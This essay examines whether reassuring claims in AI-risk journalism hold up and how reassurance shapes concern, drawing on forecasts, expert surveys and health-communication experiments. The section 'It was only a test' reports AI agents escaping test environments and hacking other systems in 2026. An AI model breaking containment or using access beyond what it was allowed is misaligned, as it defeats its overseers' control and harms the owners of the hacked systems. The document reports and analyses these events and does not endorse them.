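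Both descriptions could be accurate, because Hashim was talking about journalists in general and Read about a few prominent columnists. Marcus saw the same split within the Times. He praised its reporters but accused its opinion side of having lost balance. Someone who relied mainly on columns in the spring of 2025 would have read that AGI was coming, but might have found more doubt in news stories.

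Weiss-Blatt thinks the coverage has been far too frightening. Her evidence includes a 2023 TIME cover with the words "The End of Humanity" and a headline about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator". She writes that doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media. Counts of AI news don't support that claim. The 27-country study found existential risk in less than 3% of the AI articles that could be read. Her readership figures partly support her, because a few frightening stories can reach more people than many dull ones.

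She also advises reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work. She is especially worried that stories leave out effective altruism and its wealthy donors. These are good questions, and they apply just as well to people who reassure. A company selling AI or a politician courting investment can have as much reason to calm the public as a safety nonprofit has to alarm it. Hashim has a stake too, as grants director at Tarbell, which funds the AI journalism Hashim wants more of.

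Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, criticize the wider debate more than the press. They work with AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They criticize, for example, a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people, outweighs any present injustice. This is a serious objection to the reasoning of some philosophers, but news stories about extinction rarely depend on that calculation. A 5% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive would be grave even without counting future people.

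Their criticism of inevitability is more useful for judging news. They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. The claim that "AGI is far away" has a similar flaw, because it makes the date sound fixed when companies and governments can speed up or slow down development.

### Nature's editorial and the reply

In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, the journal Nature's editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps tech firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

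Price and Connelly replied the following month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and the philosopher Huw Price later published a fuller version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). Its title is a proposed slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The rule follows from comparing the harm done by two kinds of error. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to avoid convicting innocent people. Price argues that if wrongly dismissing a warning could kill everyone, the burden of proof falls heavily on whoever wants to dismiss it.

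Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights.

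AI researchers' own estimates are much higher. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is 5,000 times NASA's target and 500,000 times Price's aviation figure, although both of those figures are risks per flight and the researchers were estimating one risk for all future AI.

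Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of Nature's argument that concerns public attention. They showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, or no headlines. The existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second of the three experiments, they lowered ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment found no drop.

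Answers given just after reading headlines don't show what editors choose to publish or how donors spend their money, so Nature's editors could still be right about distraction in coverage and funding. Müller and Spielkamp note that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but that figure alone doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to problems such as bias.

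Nature's claim that extinction talk shields companies from government regulation looks weaker. Weiss-Blatt, who also dislikes doomsday coverage, blames it for the opposite result, saying that "stringent AI bills" followed the headlines of 2023. The claim also fits poorly with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of companies developing the most advanced AI signed in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

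Price's rule also has limits. It explains why a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention, but not how much attention or how much people should give up to reduce it. Slowing AI would delay its benefits, and Price says little about that delay. Price acknowledges that the rule, applied without limit, could forbid almost anything if someone claimed a large enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates of AI risk are very far from tiny, which makes the argument depend on the kind of personal judgment that Müller and Spielkamp distrust. But NASA's engineers also lacked large trials, and someone still had to decide whether to launch.

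Under the rule, a reporter can still quote an expert who thinks extinction is unlikely, but "unlikely" is not enough to show that the danger is safe to ignore.

### "AGI is far away"

Researchers' forecasts have changed a lot. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts later surveyed larger groups using a different definition. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for a 50% chance in those surveys moved 13 years closer, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which were about a year apart.

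These dates are rough. Researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to answer, and different wordings of the question produce substantially different dates. Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to check, and by late 2026 the predicted dates for quite a few had passed.

One forecast concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared this and other forecasts with 18 months of results.

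| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
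| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

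Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. A surprising result also doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in 2025 the median member of an expert panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Events with that probability do happen. But bad luck is a poor explanation when most of the misses are in the same direction.

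AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to support the reassurance. It grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had a settled result, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Hinton's suggestion that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code also missed its deadline.

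Five famous predictions are a small and unusual sample, and this way of grading counts a prediction that came true late as a failure. For example, AI did go on to write most of the code at the leading labs, but later than predicted. The results are therefore compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders tend to predict advances too early. They give reporters reason to doubt a chief executive's exact date, but not to conclude that AGI must be decades away.

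Some current AI forecasts have very short timelines. On November 25, 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI, as the name suggests, is a lower bar than a machine that outperforms people at everything.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. They later revised that figure to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, the most bullish of them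 had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. A forecast that changes this quickly could change back, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to three times the historical rate.

Dan Linna's remark to ABC7 Chicago that most experts think a threatening AGI is "many breakthroughs away" had some support. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, Field (2025) found that only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. Marcus cites a survey by a leading AI society in which more than 84% said neural networks alone would not be enough. But both surveys predate the results in Todd's table, and neither shows how long the missing breakthroughs will take.

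It has been fairly safe to say that AGI won't arrive within the year, but the claim that it is decades away has become hard to defend. If a story says only that AGI is "far away", readers could take it to mean either.

### "Current AI is dumb"

When Arvind Narayanan told the BBC in May 2023 that AI was too limited to be dangerous, the claim was reasonable, but evidence for it goes out of date quickly. In April 2025, Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed AI's weaknesses for Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. They described a chatbot that played rock-paper-scissors by announcing its move first, lost every round and attributed this to its opponent reading robot minds. They also discussed a known fault in image generators, but a note in the published version explains that a newer technique had already fixed it.

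Reassurance based on what AI can't yet do can become outdated within months, as the test ARC-AGI-3 shows. It consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. Those results would have given a reporter a strong example of AI's limits. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

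That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored lower on the standard setup, at 70.3%, but even that is a large change in eight months. Some of the success came from the software around the model, which matters for comparing models but less for judging what AI can do, since companies and users can adapt the software too.

AI still makes mistakes that people find strange. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these problems than with text.

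A reporter can still accurately write that the best AI is unreliable at some easy tasks. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on the danger. Unreliability is an obstacle for an AI that would need to carry out a long plan without a mistake. It is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. In a system that controls something important, unreliability is itself a hazard.

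Skeptics have also been wrong about what AI would soon do. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that arrived in 2026. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had good reason to criticize companies for missing deadlines, but people who say that something won't happen deserve the same scrutiny.

### "It was only a test"

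In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other systems, so the reassurance that "it was only a test" was accurate only about where the incidents began.

The companies had removed the models' safeguards, but that is not much comfort, because a closed test environment is meant to hold a model whose safeguards are off. When a model gets out, the containment has failed, and better safeguards on the public version don't fix that.

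Calling an incident a test makes it sound less worrying, and may also reduce official oversight of it. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing beyond the reach of EU law.

### What better AI doesn't settle

AI's growing capability weakens the argument that it is too limited to be dangerous, but doesn't show that extinction is likely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself. Such results alone don't show that AI's general intelligence will keep accelerating through self-improvement. Even a very capable system could cause extinction only if it had harmful goals, or served someone who did,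 and people failed to stop it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the risk at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. LeCun has "zero concerns".

A reporter could accurately quote the 2023 AI Impacts survey in support of either an alarming or a reassuring headline, but either finding alone would leave out something important. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But researchers also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, giving an average chance of 52% to good or extremely good long-run effects and 27% to bad or extremely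 bad ones, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

An expert can be both worried and reassuring about AI risk. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% agreed with both. A reporter who quoted only one of the two answers could make the same person sound either worried or reassuring.

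Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about it. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and some of the safety researchers came from a fellowship on AI risk, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. The headline of UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". But someone whose biggest worry was misinformation could also believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. By November 2026, more than half the AI researchers in another survey favored slowing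 or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

The claim that present harms deserve priority rests partly on facts that can change. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that if the signers of the extinction statement really believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers at once. Most signers probably did not believe this in 2023. In 2026 some leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, so the argument that the danger is not urgent needs new support.

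The rest of the claim is a value judgment. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that society can discuss both kinds of risk, and that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. That eases the conflict but doesn't remove it, because newspapers have limited front-page space and governments have a limited number of inspectors. People who agree on every forecast and test score could still disagree about how to weigh a definite injustice to some people today against a possible catastrophe for everyone later.

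## How has reassurance about other hazards affected concern?

The effect of a reassuring statement on readers is a separate question from its accuracy. Few researchers have studied this effect in news about AI, but many have studied it for diseases, vaccines and medical symptoms. Their results can help decide between conflicting predictions about how reassurance affects concern.

### Why reassurance might lower concern, or raise it

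Psychologists call an event distant if it seems far off in time or space, likely to affect only other kinds of people, or unlikely to happen. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the best-known theory of psychological distance, argue that people think about distant events more abstractly. An abstract danger is easier to put aside than one people can picture, so telling readers that AGI is decades away should make them worry less. A later danger also leaves more time to prepare, which is a simpler reason to expect less worry. Research on climate change only partly supports this prediction. In surveys, people who see climate change as distant tend to be less concerned, but experiments that make it seem closer have had mixed results.

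Experiments on two-sided messages typically give one group only the arguments for a claim and another group the arguments on both sides. In 1999 the persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled about a hundred such comparisons in a meta-analysis. Two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages when they answered the opposing arguments, and slightly less persuasive when they didn't, except in advertising, where leaving the arguments unanswered made no difference compared with a one-sided message.

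Suppose a story reports a researcher's warning about extinction and then quotes a critic who calls it overblown. O'Keefe's finding predicts that, compared with the warning alone, adding the critic will lower readers' concern if nobody answers the criticism, but raise it if the researcher explains why the critic is wrong. This research may not apply well to news stories, though, because they don't usually argue for a side. Some readers may take the critic's view as the story's main message and the warning as the objection.

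Sandman (1998), a risk communication consultant, expects reassurance to backfire with some audiences even when nobody disputes it. In *The Seesaw of Risk Communication*, he argues that people who see merit on both sides of a question tend to focus on the side the speaker neglects. If an official keeps repeating that a catastrophe is improbable, they will dwell on how bad it would be, and vice versa. An expert who tells a half-worried reader that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone could therefore leave that reader more worried.

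Sandman offers the seesaw as practical advice, without data, and limits it to ambivalent people. The limit is sensible, but it makes the rule hard to refute, because a defender can say that any audience that believes what it hears wasn't ambivalent.

### Two hosts and one virus

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic allowed an unusually good comparison between warning and reassurance. In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) studied the audiences of Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, who hosted the two most popular cable news programs in the US. Both programs were conservative opinion shows that aired back to back on Fox News, and the researchers found that they had covered similar topics in similar ways in 2019.

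Tucker Carlson's and Sean Hannity's coverage of the coronavirus diverged in early 2020. Carlson began warning in late January that the virus was a serious threat. Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played down the danger and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March, after President Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was treating the virus as seriously as Carlson did.

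On April 3, the researchers surveyed Republicans aged 55 or older, of whom 1,045 watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked these viewers when they had first changed their behavior because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers had done so four to five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. Carlson's viewers were also 11.7 percentage points more likely than viewers of other Fox shows to have acted before March 1, while Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely.

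People reported these dates from memory, and those who didn't want to worry may have already preferred Hannity. The researchers therefore also examined county records. After they adjusted for Fox's overall popularity and many other local differences, counties that favored Hannity over Carlson had more cases from early March and more deaths from mid-March.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked for places where people would have watched Hannity for reasons unrelated to the show's content. Some people watch whatever is on at a certain hour, so the show draws more of these viewers in areas where Fox is popular and many televisions are on during its time slot. Using these differences between areas, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's raised deaths by 26% as of March 28. The simpler comparison of counties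 showed a 4% difference on the same date, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The order of events supports the researchers' explanation. The difference in coverage peaked in mid-February, the difference in behavior about two weeks later, and the difference in cases about two weeks after that. The differences shrank once Hannity's coverage caught up with Carlson's. A permanent difference between the two audiences, such as one being less healthy, would not produce this pattern.

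The results fit the prediction that people take fewer precautions when a trusted source plays down a danger. Both audiences moved toward their host's view, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Sandman's seesaw rule. But Fox viewers who chose these hosts may not have been ambivalent, so the rule could still hold for people who are.

The study doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reassurance, because the two programs differed most in mid-February, when Hannity wasn't discussing the virus at all. His viewers may have acted late because they had heard no warning, rather than because anyone had reassured them. For much of February, politicians of both parties and experts including Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, also suggested that the US would probably contain the virus. Carlson's early warning was unusual, so the county results may show its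 benefit as much as the harm of playing down the danger.

Viewers may rely on opinion shows for facts. In December 2020 Bursztyn and colleagues offered Fox and MSNBC viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a particular date. Participants could choose one clip to help them. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion show over a straight news program, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. A columnist who remarks that AGI is far away may likewise influence regular readers as much as a carefully reported story.

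### One dissenter against many experts

Hannity and Carlson each presented one view of the virus, while a story with reassurance framing presents two. Researchers have studied a type of two-sided coverage called false balance, in which a reporter gives a small minority of experts the same weight as a large majority.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism or about something else. The articles on the claim gave arguments for it, against it, or both. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, which partly accounted for their lower certainty. In a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine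 controversy* (2013), readers of a balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

In both experiments the dissenters were raising the alarm, so balanced coverage made readers more worried. In news about climate change, the dissenters usually tell people not to worry. False balance helps whichever side has less support among experts, so its effect on readers' concern depends on whether that side is warning or reassuring them.

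Reassurance can lower concern when most experts support it. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports an experiment with 206 American adults. Those who read about the medical consensus on vaccine safety rated the risk of vaccines at 2.93 on average, compared with 3.51 for those who didn't. The comparison group had only 43 people, so these figures are rough. A statement about consensus also helps when experts are giving a warning. Northwestern University describes a study in which such a statement reduced the weight that readers gave to people who deny climate change.

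Even exact figures about expert opinion don't fully protect readers. For Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, participants saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
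| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some of the 393 participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. For the carbon tax and taxi statements, these comments made people think the panel was much more divided, although the true percentages were on the same screen. They also made people less likely to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. For the automation and minimum wage statements, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference to how much people thought they agreed.

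The order of the comments also affected participants' answers, but only to the question about policy. Those who read the agreeing economist first averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87 for those who read the disagreeing economist first. A reporter's choice of which expert to quote first may therefore influence whether readers think the government has grounds to act.

Koehler asked what people thought about experts, not how worried they were. The effect also varies more across studies than these results suggest. Koehler describes an earlier experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In *Conflicting stories about public scientific controversies*, Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave 242 college students news stories that agreed or disagreed with each other. According to Koehler, disagreement made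 the science seem more uncertain on one issue and less uncertain on another.

### Contradictions from one story to the next

Readers often see a warning and a reassurance on different days. Haigh and Birch (2021), in *When ‘Scientists Say’ Coffee Is Good for You One Day*, cite two headlines about fasting diets. In 2017 ABC News reported that such a diet could reverse diabetes, and in 2018 the Guardian reported that these diets might raise the risk of diabetes. Someone following AI news in September 2026 could similarly have read that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and then, days later, that such fears were overblown.

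Health research links conflicting advice with confusion more than with calm. Vijaykumar, McNeill and Simpson (2021), in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, surveyed 676 people in Britain, nearly 40% of whom had seen some or a lot of conflicting advice about nutrition. People who had seen more of it on television and online news were more confused. Backlash, meaning negative feelings about nutrition advice in general, was higher among people who had heard more conflicting advice from health professionals, but lower among those who had seen more of it on social media and health websites. A single survey can't show whether the conflicting advice caused any of these reactions.

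Confusion may still stop people from acting. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a study of young women's intentions to get the HPV vaccine, cites research showing that two-sided health information can make people more ambivalent and more reluctant to follow recommendations. A confused person might do nothing despite being as worried as before. Researchers would mistake this for complacency if they measured only behavior, and would miss the inaction if they measured only worry.

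In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) distinguish expert disagreement from two other sources of uncertainty, gaps in knowledge and technical uncertainty. They describe earlier research on the effects of communicating uncertainty as inconsistent. Readers may therefore respond differently to a report that nobody knows when AGI will arrive than to one that quotes two experts giving different dates.

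### "Your symptoms are normal"

A calming remark can also change what people do because they take it as advice. Lawal, Chew and Amir (2026), in *Reassurance through normalization inadvertently suppresses treatment*, ran 14 studies with 9,371 participants on how people respond when a doctor calls symptoms normal. In one experiment, 400 people read about a friend with menopause symptoms whose doctor offered a choice between taking daily medication and dealing with the symptoms. In one version, the doctor first said that the symptoms were normal and that most people experience them at some point.

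That remark lowered participants' inclination to choose medication by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. In other experiments, similar remarks reduced interest in treating dental pain, migraines and seasonal allergies.

Few of the doctors surveyed expected this. The researchers surveyed 210 physicians, and 43% said they would use such a remark with a patient who had menopause symptoms. Only 9% of those physicians thought it would make the patient less likely to seek treatment, and 46% thought it would make treatment more likely.

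Patients might want less treatment because they conclude that their symptoms are mild, or because they think the doctor is advising against treatment. In an experiment about dental pain, the remark led people to believe that the dentist saw the pain as less severe and was less in favor of medication. When the researchers analyzed the two beliefs together, only the belief about medication predicted what people wanted to do. Telling people only that dental pain is common had no significant effect on their choice.

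This explanation is plausible but not certain, because participants said what they would do before they answered questions about the dentist, and some may have adjusted their view of the dentist to match their choice. Participants were also asked how severe the dentist thought the pain was, not how worried they themselves would be, so the experiment shows that reassurance can reduce action but not how it affects concern.

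Clearer wording reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. For migraines, the remark alone lowered interest in medication by 0.94 points. The drop was 0.44 points when the doctor also expressed support for treatment, and 0.62 points when the doctor explained that, because such symptoms are normal, clinicians know a lot about managing them. Amir said in a statement that doctors shouldn't stop reassuring patients but "should make their meaning unmistakable" (HealthDay, 2026).

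Readers of ABC7 Chicago's story could make the same kind of mistake. Hank Hoffmann said AI by itself doesn't pose a threat, but he also saw a use for slowing its development. Someone who noticed only the first statement might assume he considered a slowdown unnecessary. The migraine results suggest that stating his policy views clearly would help but might not fully remove the false impression.

Participants in these experiments judged written scenarios online, and many had probably never had the symptoms. Patients in pain might pay less attention to a doctor's choice of words.

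### Good news that people didn't believe

Reassurance may have little effect on people who already expect bad news. Gamp and Renner (2016), in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback*, invented a mild illness called Tucson Chronic Fatigue Syndrome and invited people to take an online test for it. Participants first guessed their chance of developing the illness within ten years. The researchers then told them, at random, that their risk was 28% or 38%.

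The researchers did this with 187 people and again with 565, and focused on those who received the 28% result, which was good news for anyone who had guessed a higher number. Afterward, participants rated their own risk and an average person's risk on a ten-point scale.

| Experiment | Participant's own guess | Own risk afterward | Average person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 people | Below 28% | 2.62 | 3.65 |
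| 187 people | Above 28% | 4.20 | 3.72 |
| 565 people | Below 28% | 2.58 | 3.51 |
| 565 people | Above 28% | 4.88 | 4.22 |

Everyone in the table received the same result, but those who had expected a worse one still felt at greater risk than those who had expected a better one. In the larger experiment, they also thought their risk was higher than an average person's. Misunderstanding percentages doesn't seem to explain this, because participants in that experiment also received a figure for people of their age and gender and adjusted their ratings of other people to match it.

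People can also doubt real test results. Gamp and Renner cite a study in which 44% of patients who received a personal estimate of their colon cancer risk believed their actual risk was higher. Such doubt can be reasonable, because a person who wrongly accepts good news may stop taking precautions.

Gamp and Renner call this pattern a lack of reassurance, which overstates it. People who had guessed a high number were more worried to begin with, so they could have become much calmer and still ended up more worried than the others. The experiments can't show how much anyone's concern fell, because participants gave a percentage before the result and a rating out of ten after it. A 28% risk also isn't very comforting, and average risk ratings were only about 0.1 points lower among people who received that result than among those who received 38%.

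The findings also don't confirm Sandman's seesaw, which predicts that reassurance makes ambivalent people more concerned, because Gamp and Renner sorted people by how much risk they expected, not by how ambivalent they were. To test the seesaw, researchers would have to measure ambivalence first and then give a reassuring statement to some people and none to others, which none of the experiments described here did.

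### How much of this applies to AI?

The false balance experiments apply least well to the question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because experts disagree about it. In Koehler's study, a pair of opposing comments distorted people's impressions mainly when the economists largely agreed. So a story that quotes one worried AI researcher and one unworried one probably doesn't mislead readers much about whether experts are divided.

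In Field's survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is closer to the economists' 86% agreement about taxi prices than to their 40% agreement about automation. If the figure holds for AI experts in general, quoting a critic who thinks nobody should be concerned could be more misleading on this narrower question, by making experts look more divided than they are.

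Balanced coverage could also make readers too worried. Koehler suggests that people who see two opposing views may be drawn toward the middle. If a story contrasted Marcus Williams's reported 70% estimate with the median of 5% from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, readers might settle on a figure several times higher than the typical researcher's, though Koehler didn't test estimates like these.

A bigger obstacle to comparing AI with COVID-19 or medical symptoms is that a person who fears extinction from AI can do very little alone, apart from voting, contacting politicians or deciding where to work. Fox viewers could avoid crowds, and a patient with migraines can take medication. A delay of several days in washing hands has no obvious counterpart for AI. The most relevant outcome for AI is support for regulation or a slowdown, and Koehler's question about government policy comes closest to measuring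 that. Warnings that leave people with nothing to do may make them fatalistic, which is a different problem from complacency.

The symptom study may still apply, because readers can infer what an expert wants governments to do, just as patients infer what a doctor wants them to do. But Lawal's group found a weaker effect for life-threatening conditions, which they expected because people have little doubt that such conditions need treatment. Although extinction would be far worse than any symptom, people disagree about whether AI calls for drastic action, so it is hard to say which of the medical cases AI risk resembles.

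The amount of exposure differs as well. Hannity's regular viewers could watch the show every weeknight, and for weeks it left out the warning entirely. Most people see few stories about AI and extinction, and those that include reassurance usually mention the warning too. A single calming quotation probably has a much smaller effect than Hannity's program did. Years of similar remarks from columnists, officials and companies could together have a larger effect, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

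The effects of Hannity's coverage also faded quickly, because within weeks the virus had spread too widely to play down credibly. Evidence about AI risk may not be as prompt or obvious. Someone who wrongly believes that AGI is decades away could go on believing it for years, and a catastrophe that proved the belief wrong would come too late to help. Smaller incidents, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, could warn people earlier, but people can dismiss those as tests.

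## Does reassurance make readers less worried about AI?

Hardly anyone has tested reassurance directly in messages about AI, and the closest test was partly accidental. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up, for AI Impacts (a group that surveys AI researchers), arguments that AI threatens humanity. They ran what Grace (2024) called a "casual little survey" to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. In the first round, participants saw each argument with counterarguments underneath, and most of those who changed their minds became less worried.

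### The AI Impacts poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a study that Grace and Young ran in four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling they found it, and estimated the probability again.

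AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarizes one argument in four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own; they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; the systems will be competent enough to gain power; and AI will therefore end up controlling the future in ways that conflict with human interests. It then lists "selected counterarguments".

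Of the 40 people in the first round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 gave the same answer twice. Many of those who lowered it also said the argument was fairly compelling, which confused Grace and Young. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

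A sign test shows how surprising a split of 21 to 7 would be if people had moved up or down at random. It ignores the 12 who didn't move and treats each of the other 28 as a coin toss. The chance that at least 21 of 28 tosses come up "down" is:

(ways to get 21 or more "down" out of 28) ÷ (all possible outcomes) = 1,683,218 ÷ 268,435,456 ≈ 0.0063

The usual practice is to double this figure, which gives about 0.013, because a split of 21 to 7 in the other direction would have been just as surprising. Luck alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 80 tries.

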